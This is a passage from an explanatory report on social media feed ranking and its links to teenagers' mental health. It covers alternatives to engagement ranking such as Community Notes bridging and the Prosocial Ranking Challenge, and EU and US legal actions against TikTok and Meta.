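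Researchers can adjust only for influences the survey records, which don't include an inherited tendency to anxiety, for instance. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. New Mexico's high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. For that gap to produce Ward's figure of 26% for depression, nearly every student would have to use social media that often. Ward probably chose a comparison group that used it much less, or perhaps not at all.

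Teenagers who barely use social media are unusual, since 77% nationally use it several times a day. Young and colleagues found that only 53% of American Indian and Alaska Native students did, and suggested that poor broadband in tribal areas might be a reason. In a state with a large Native American population, light users may differ from heavy users in ways that have little to do with social media.

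The main objection in court came from Meta's expert Justin McCrary, who said Ward's findings were correlations (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*). The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and Ward's analysis reasonable and consistent with other testimony. The judge also wrote that he would have expected Meta's methods to increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss even without the percentages, so the ruling doesn't depend on the 21% figure.

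The arithmetic itself isn't outlandish. Pickavance, O’Nions and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, and measured anxiety and depression in 5,399 of them. They asked what would happen if the link with social media were causal. Limiting everyone to three hours a day would cut the share with clinical-level symptoms from 10.7% to 9.5%. A limit of one hour would cut it to about 8.5%, which is 21% fewer cases. (One of the researchers was Amy Orben, the sceptic, and the paper says it can't show that the link is causal.)

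The Bradford figures also show how the same effect can sound trivial or alarming. If symptoms follow a bell curve, an average improvement of only 0.13 standard deviations would be enough to reduce the number of pupils above that threshold by 21%, because a small shift in the average moves many pupils across it.

Ward's estimate implies a larger shift, because his definition of a concern includes nearly half of young people. On the same bell-curve assumption, removing 21% of those cases would require an improvement of about 0.25 SD, about four times the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found when adults left Facebook. That smaller improvement would remove about 5% of the cases. Participants in the Melbourne study were 1.29 times as likely to have high depressive symptoms after using social media for more than two hours a day as after using it for less than one. If half of all teenagers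 are in the heavier group, that implies an attributable fraction of about 13%, between the other two figures.

These conversions are rough, because leaving one app for a few weeks is a smaller change than growing up without any, and teenagers may be more sensitive than adults. But the fraction shrinks as the evidence better rules out other explanations, which is a good reason to think 21% is too high. Even 5% would be about 24 young people in every 1,000, which is a lot for a consumer product. These numbers cover everything teenagers do on every social app, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking, or even of Meta.

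### The benefits, and who is most at risk

The Bradford pupils were mostly positive about social media. When the researchers asked about good experiences, 77% chose connecting with friends, 68% enjoyable content and 54% learning new things. The most common bad experience was being the subject of unpleasant posts (16%), and 57% reported no bad experiences. These answers help explain why the pupils would resist a ban, but they don't prove that the pupils are unharmed, because teenagers may not notice lost sleep or slow changes in mood.

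The New Mexico court accepted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support they may lack offline. In the national survey, students who used social media frequently were more likely overall to have considered suicide, but the link was not statistically significant among students who didn't identify as heterosexual. Young and colleagues suggest that supportive online communities may protect some of these students. Those who used social media often also reported more online bullying, so frequent use may bring them both more support and more bullying.

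The evidence of above-average risk is strongest for girls in early adolescence. The Melbourne study found its largest effect on depression in girls aged 12 to 13, and earlier British research linked social media use to lower life satisfaction in girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Boys are also at risk. Across adolescence, the Melbourne study found about as many extra cases of high depressive symptoms in boys as in girls, although the boys' baseline rate was lower.

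Teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies are another group likely to be harmed, since internal research found that Instagram showed them about three times as much material related to eating disorders as it showed other teenagers. Ranking is a more plausible cause of harm here than in social media use generally, because a system that predicts engagement will show a worried teenager more of whatever they linger on. The students most harmed by Facebook's arrival also seemed prone to comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but they had to seek out those comparisons themselves.

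## Can feeds be ranked by something better than engagement?

A platform that wants to rely less on engagement can collect other signals, such as survey answers or quality ratings. It can optimize for another goal, such as having people still use the service a year later. It can also have a language model score what posts express, or let users and outside developers decide how the feed works. Most real systems combine several of these and still give predicted engagement some weight.

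A chronological feed is the simplest alternative, but people use a platform much less when it switches them to one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared results with academics. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to stay. In Twitter's long-running test, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Any replacement therefore has to compete with a ranking that people use more, even if they don't always like what it shows them.

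### Surveys and quality ratings

Platforms usually ask users about a single post, for example whether it was worth their time. Like YouTube, they survey a small random sample of users, predict everyone else's answers, and add the predictions to the value model. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this.

In the earlier example, posts A and B scored 0.19 and 0.29 on predicted engagement. Suppose Maya has a 0.6 chance of saying post A was worth her time and a 0.3 chance of saying so about post B. If the survey prediction has a weight of 0.5, post A scores 0.19 + 0.30 = 0.49 and post B scores 0.29 + 0.15 = 0.44, so post A now ranks above post B.

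The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Even rough predictions can change a feed. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

A quality rating scores the post itself, regardless of who sees it. Paid raters or trained models might assess whether a post is clickbait or links to a page that is mostly adverts. Staff from several platforms said that the posts with the highest predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, especially on politics and health. Facebook responded in 2021 by no longer using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

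### Less engagement now, more use later

Quality ratings would be a pure cost to a company if they only reduced engagement. Cunningham and colleagues collected two cases in which the early loss turned into a gain:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's |
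| Facebook removed some quality ratings from a test group's ranking | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after a month | After two years, the group was less active than other users |

A company that relied on a short test would have made the wrong decision both times, as Facebook would have with notifications. This is probably because clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes the app slightly less worth opening later.

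Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys improve retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) has since described a survey measure that predicted whether people would return the next day better than engagement signals did. When a social media platform added it to the last stage of ranking, A/B tests showed higher engagement and retention and less low-quality content. Returning the next day is a fairly short-term goal, though, and people can return out of habit.

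The main obstacle to ranking feeds directly for wellbeing is measurement. Changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too small for most tests to show whether a change was good or bad. About six months after its "meaningful social interactions" change, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those without it. Platforms had more success with specific problems, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

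### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software chooses which notes everyone sees, but it doesn't rank the posts.

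Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which is a small version of the matrix factorisation used to predict film ratings:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, bᵤ is the rater's generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software learns these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. The note's intercept, bₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. A film service would use the whole formula to predict what Maya will like. Community Notes uses only the intercept, so each note gets one score for everybody.

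Suppose raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, 80% of them are on the +1 side, and μ and everyone's generosity are zero. Note 1's intercept plus its viewpoint must equal 1.0, and its intercept minus its viewpoint must equal 0.2, so its intercept is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0.4.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the +1 side | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rating from the −1 side | 0.2 | 0.7 |
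| Average rating | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's intercept | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Note 1 has a higher average rating than Note 2 because the larger side rates it very highly, but Note 2 has the higher intercept, which would not change if the sides were equal in size.

The real system also penalises large numbers, intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the penalty on the intercept works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. If each note in the example has 20 ratings and the raters' viewpoints stay fixed, the intercepts shrink to about 0.38 for note 1 and 0.42 for note 2. X requires at least 0.40, so only note 2 passes. With 25 ratings in the same proportions, note 1 would just pass too. The formula makes it harder to publish a note that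 mostly appeals to one side, but doesn't rule it out.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this method with a simple rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the simple rule. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging method's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about 10 and 3 percentage points respectively.

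### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X publishes are mostly accurate, and people respond to them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, cite two studies by outside researchers. In one, researchers judged 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. In the other, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

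Speed is a bigger problem. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that got a helpful note took more than 15.3 hours to get one. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the post's total reposts.

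X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get one that contributors rate as helpful. Accurate notes on the most polarising subjects, such as national elections, are the least likely to appear. Small languages do badly because they have too few raters. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of them had no helpful notes.

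Since September 2025, X has increased the supply of notes by letting outside developers run AI systems that write them. Human contributors still decide which ones to publish. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of helpful notes, but its notes took up only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deleted notes that were doing badly.

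But more notes also compete for the same raters. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors and AI systems submitted 59% more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met every main requirement except the intercept threshold. About a third had good enough ratings to pass but needed more of them. Many will never get them, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings after the first day.

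Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published about three-quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. People who graded a sample found these additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule had published. However, notes that both rules published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule, so most would still miss the period when a post spreads fastest.

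The same idea can rank posts or comments. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that a politically mixed audience approved of were much higher in quality than those popular with only one side. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a small non-profit platform, Sparkable, that gives more visibility to posts rated highly by people who have disagreed before. Feeds of this kind are still rare, so the best evidence comes from an experiment that researchers ran without the platforms' help.

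### Five algorithms in the 2024 election

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Judges chose three of the algorithms in a competition the team held for researchers, and the team added two of its own. The team assigned two-sevenths of the 9,386 American participants to an unaltered feed and one-seventh to each algorithm. As in Piccardi's experiment on X, a browser extension changed the feeds.

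| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 SD † |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 SD |
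| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 SD |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD † |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD † |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The combined effect is tiny. It includes a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap in warmth between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. The effect is also less certain than the headline suggests. The researchers planned ten main outcomes, and if none of them had really changed, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is somewhat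 reassuring, but they aren't independent because they share a comparison group.

The algorithms had no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, or knowledge of the news, even when the algorithm added news. General trust in other people rose slightly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and political news can be unpleasant to read even if it makes someone less hostile.

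The effects on time spent differed by platform. These are changes in minutes per day:

| Algorithm | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 † | +0.48 † | −0.22 † |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 † | +0.36 † | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 † | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38 † | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.37 † | +0.32 † | −0.20 † |

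† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement, and the increase on X supports this. But a third of a minute is a large change for people who averaged only about three minutes a day on X and five and a half on Facebook in the browser. The combined results are a gain of roughly 11% on X and a loss of roughly 7% on Facebook. Kuaishou adopted a whole new recommender that raised time spent by about 1%, so Facebook would hardly consider a 7% loss small.

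The figures in the bottom row are almost identical to those for the two bridging algorithms alone, while a simple average of all five algorithms would put the gain on X at only about 0.13 minutes. The combined result for time is therefore probably weak evidence about the other three.

The experiment covered only desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Three of the algorithms started in October. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, but the dropout rate was similar in every group. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. An experiment on individuals can't test this.

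### Letting users decide

If people disagree about what a good feed is, a platform could let each person choose, but most people don't use the settings. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. In a Meta test described in an internal document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

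People who don't use a feed's controls may still be unhappy with the default. Young users told Meta that changing their notification settings was overwhelming, and one platform increased the use of a control up to tenfold by making it easier to find. The few people who do use controls can improve the feed for everyone. When Facebook trained a model on the posts people had dismissed and used it in ranking, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10% and more people said posts were worth their time.

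Third-party feeds require less effort from users, who can pick a feed that someone else designed. Bluesky already allows this, and members of Stray's team are building open-source tools for it through the GreenEarth project, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. A language model could also let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. Some platform staff at the 2024 workshop liked this idea but doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write a full sentence.

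Users can also act together without the platform's permission. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also models a recommender that has too little data to learn a minority's tastes and so shows that group the same popular items as everyone else. In this model, if enough people in the majority interact with a niche item, the recommender starts showing it to the people who would like it. The boost has to be large enough to change what the recommender learns, but not so large that it infers that the people helping like the item themselves.

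They tested this on records from the book site Goodreads by adding interactions with ten niche books and their authors to the histories of 80% of mainstream readers. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of any group, and a group could use the same technique to promote propaganda.

### Who chooses the values?

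Raising a post's rank for compassion and lowering it for moral outrage is a value judgment. A post condemning a real injustice may express outrage for good reason, and burying it favors one side. Stray and colleagues respond that they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it. But they also chose the formula, which gives toxicity half as much weight as the bridging qualities.

Engagement-based ranking isn't neutral either, as people often point out. When X raised the weight of replies between friends, it made a choice about what people should see. Every feed reflects someone's values, but that doesn't justify any particular choice or explain why researchers or executives should make it.

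Bridging lets raters make part of the decision, but it still favours whatever both sides can accept, which is a poor test of truth when one side rejects an accurate claim. Asking users what they want avoids that problem but can create others. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feeds lost much of the political content from the other side. Surveys also let the company choose the question. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find misinformation, but it didn't let the users who answered choose the policy.

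*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* proposed letting people set their own values, which is the most direct answer to this objection. But few people change settings, so the company's default would still determine what most people see.

### Can people game the new measures?

People have a reason to manipulate any measure that affects ranking. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could stop helpful notes from appearing, and research showing that accounts could pretend to disagree on most subjects so that their agreement counted as bridging. Meta adopted a version of the system in 2025 and publishes only 6% of proposed notes. It judged the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also warned of risks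 under repressive governments and during elections and conflicts.

Defences against manipulation have drawbacks. The original Birdwatch ignored people whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time, and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings, and the system is now short of both. Random surveys are harder to manipulate, because an organised group can't choose when the platform surveys its members.

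Engagement is also easy to manipulate. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. The operators mostly reposted material that had already been popular. A replacement therefore only has to be harder to manipulate than clicks and shares. A mixture of signals probably is, because an attacker has to fake several at once.

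### Would a platform that acts alone lose users?

The losses from chronological feeds make this fear reasonable, but those feeds remove nearly all ranking. Adding quality ratings to an engagement-based feed eventually had the opposite effect at Facebook and YouTube. On X, four of the five algorithms in the election experiment appeared to increase time spent, although only two of those increases were statistically significant.

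Companies have good reason to adopt changes like these, and large platforms have already adopted some. The harder cases are changes that help society or a minority of users but permanently reduce use. Zuckerberg resisted further limits on reshare chains for a similar reason, and a company with close competitors would find such a loss even harder to accept. In an online experiment, Jason Burton and colleagues found that alternative ranking rules helped people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. They suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* that regulation may be necessary because companies are reluctant to accept reduced use. A rule that applied to every large platform would at least prevent the first one to change from losing users to a rival that hadn't.

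## What do courts and regulators require of recommender systems?

The European Union has laws that bind every large platform, and in 2026 its regulators used them to challenge the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The United States has no comparable federal law, so most of the pressure on platforms there has come from lawsuits against individual companies.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, Article 27 requires all online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to users. Articles 34, 35 and 38 add duties for "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

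A platform can explain its main parameters without publishing the weights. For example, it can tell Maya that it considers which posts she is likely to reply to. That explanation would be accurate for both reply weights in the earlier example, even though changing the weight reversed the order of two posts.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data automatically to predict things like someone's interests. That version doesn't have to be chronological and could still reward engagement, for example by showing everyone in a country the videos with the most likes.

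Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act go furthest, requiring very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and take steps to reduce them. The law doesn't set numerical limits, such as a maximum share of self-harm videos in a teenager's feed, so a platform and the European Commission can disagree about whether the platform has done enough.

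Platforms that minors can use also have a general duty under Article 28 to keep them safe. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggests that these platforms adapt their recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content and, by default, switch off features that contribute to excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

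The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender.

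TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6% of which is about $11 billion.

In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Moon (2026) reported it in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, a headline that makes the matter sound more settled than it was. A preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation than to a final ruling. The company can see the evidence and reply, and the Commission may then accept changes, drop the case or issue a decision with a fine.

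Two weeks later the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, because strangers could see minors' accounts. TikTok responded more mildly than before, saying it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively" (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*).

In November, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach of EU rules over what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission was particularly worried about young people and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). For example, TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after someone presses "Not interested" (Loupia, 2026, *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes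 » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*).

This finding fits the evidence better than the popular idea of a rabbit hole. The Commission can argue that TikTok keeps supplying harmful videos to people who are already vulnerable to them, which is the best-supported claim about harmful recommendations. It doesn't need to show that TikTok makes previously contented viewers troubled.

The Commission had not announced a final decision against TikTok by early December 2026, ten months after the first finding. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was about verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it didn't settle what the law requires of ranking.

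### Two proposed European laws

The Commission has also proposed more specific rules in its KIDS Act, from September 2026, which would turn some of the Article 28 guidelines into binding law. According to Galissaire, the Act would ban designing social media or video platforms in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. It also covers recommender systems, and its protections would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the person was an adult.

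The proposed Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace an older consumer law that, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), was conceived before the "attention economy". The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

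Consumer law usually protects people when they decide whether to buy something, which is a problem if the product is a free feed. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed act counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Under that definition, a company could break the law by manipulating Maya into scrolling for another hour, even if she spent no money.

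For adults, the main remedy for addictive features is an off switch. Services would have to let people disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be expected to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The proposal's examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. It is less clear whether engagement-based ranking would need a switch too. The Commission considered switching addictive features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises this choice and cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. People who answer such consultations aren't typical consumers, so the figure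 is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

Neither proposal is law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments hadn't yet taken positions on the act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American plaintiffs face an obstacle that European regulators don't. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. New Mexico's courts apply a test that protects a company if:

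- it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
- somebody else provided that information.

Under Section 230, if a stranger posts a damaging lie about Maya on Facebook, she can sue the stranger but not Meta. For years, companies argued that the law also protected their ranking, because choosing which posts to show is a publisher's work.

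Plaintiffs have responded by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They argued that the filter and the app's reward system encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were suing over Snap's product design, not over anything a user had posted.

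*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her in a video. A different appeals court held that the algorithm was the platform's own "expressive activity". Section 230 protects platforms only from claims over information from other people, so it didn't protect TikTok from certain claims about promoting the video.

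The reasoning in *Anderson* also creates a difficulty for plaintiffs, because if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, the company can claim the protection of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". Engagement-based ranking looks a lot like such an algorithm, but real feeds are harder to classify because companies also demote clickbait, limit repeated authors and choose weights that reflect what they want people to see.

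The reasoning in *Lemmon* largely avoids this problem, because showing users their speed conveys little opinion. That reasoning is easier to apply to late-night notifications than to the order of posts.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million and assigned most of the responsibility to Meta. The case was one of the first of thousands to reach a jury, so the verdict mattered more as a sign of how other juries might decide than for the size of the award. Both companies disputed the verdict.

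The case focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, objected that these features can't be separated from the posts they deliver, because nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of videos of drying paint. On this view, a claim about design is really a claim about content, so Section 230 should block it. Critics also worry that small sites couldn't afford to defend such cases.

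Masnick is right that design and content work together, since a feed keeps people watching because it has something they want to watch. But not every design choice is a choice about content. A phone that buzzes at 3 a.m. wakes a teenager whatever the notification is about, and a company can stop sending notifications at night without removing any posts. Masnick's argument is much stronger for ranking, which is the choice of which posts people see.

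### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case had two trials. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with public health, safety or welfare. In August he found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, because Meta built them to maximise engagement even at the expense of teenagers' health and safety. He borrowed Meta's comparison of its platforms to a factory. A court can order a factory to clean up its pollution even if other factories also pollute the area and the neighbours were already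 ill. He also held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta, citing *Lemmon* and *Anderson*, because the state's claim was about the platforms' design and features.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalties. Of this, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the amounts further because other companies share the blame.

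He also ordered changes to the platforms for users under 18, but his treatment of different features varied:

| Feature | The judge's view | What he ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Among the features least connected with content | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Like counts | Among the features least connected with content | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
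| Time spent | Many teenagers find it very hard to stop | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Closely tied to how content is presented, and common across the industry | No change |
| Recommendation algorithms | The same, and the state's requests were too vague | "No abatement relief" |

The judge wrote that the algorithms can "rabbit hole" users and create harmful feedback loops, and that they combine with autoplay, infinite scroll and like counts to encourage problematic use. But he gave three reasons for not restricting them.

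One was fairness to Meta, whose competitors use similar features but weren't part of the case. Restricting Meta alone could damage its business without protecting teenagers who moved to another app. He thought legislators or the executive should make rules for a whole industry.

Another was that changing the algorithm would directly alter how Meta displays content, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He saw less risk in limiting notifications, since they often arrive when people aren't using the app.

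His last reason was that the state's requested changes were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He wrote that granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution.

The third problem is the easiest to fix. The judgment's ban on recommending teenagers to unconnected adults also limits the recommender, but it is specific enough that Meta can follow it and the state can check whether it has. An order to make recommendations "safer" would give neither side a standard to apply. A future plaintiff could propose a more precise rule, such as a limit on how many eating disorder videos a teenager sees in a week, but a rule based on content would make the constitutional problem worse.

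The judge's reasoning about speech is also hard to reconcile with his finding of liability. He held Meta responsible for its design on the grounds that the claim wasn't about content, then declined to order a change to part of that design because the change would affect content. Both positions are defensible, since paying for harm restricts a company less than being told how to arrange its feed, but an appeals court might not accept that distinction.

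The 90-hour monthly limit still allows an average of about three hours a day, and it doesn't cover TikTok or YouTube, which the judge noted were more popular among New Mexico's teenagers than Meta's platforms. To apply the limit, Meta also has to know which users are under 18. The judge considered reliable age checks essential but concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect the necessary data from younger children.

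The order relies heavily on information and does not require changes to the algorithm. Meta must show teenagers a weekly banner with links to safety material, and new teenage users will see a screen every day for their first 30 days. The screen may explain rabbit holes and how to reset their recommendations. Meta must also keep its data tools for researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who can use them. This provision has received less notice but may matter more in the long run.

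### Meta's settlement with the states

Later in August, Meta went on trial in California against four other states. Less than ten days later, it settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. Some reports refer to 47 states because the 52 include territories and the District of Columbia.

Reports also gave different totals for the money. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, separate the parts:

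| Part of the settlement | Amount | When Meta pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12 billion | Whatever its competitors do |
| Conditional | About $5 billion | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | If all the conditions are met |

The conditional part is unusual because Meta would owe more if its competitors adopted similar measures. They could do this by settling on similar terms, becoming subject to equivalent laws or complying voluntarily under verification, and they would also have to take on comparable payments. Meta would then have to block teenagers' access for longer at night and tighten their daily time limit, but it would no longer have to worry that stricter rules were sending teenagers to other apps. Within hours, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures.

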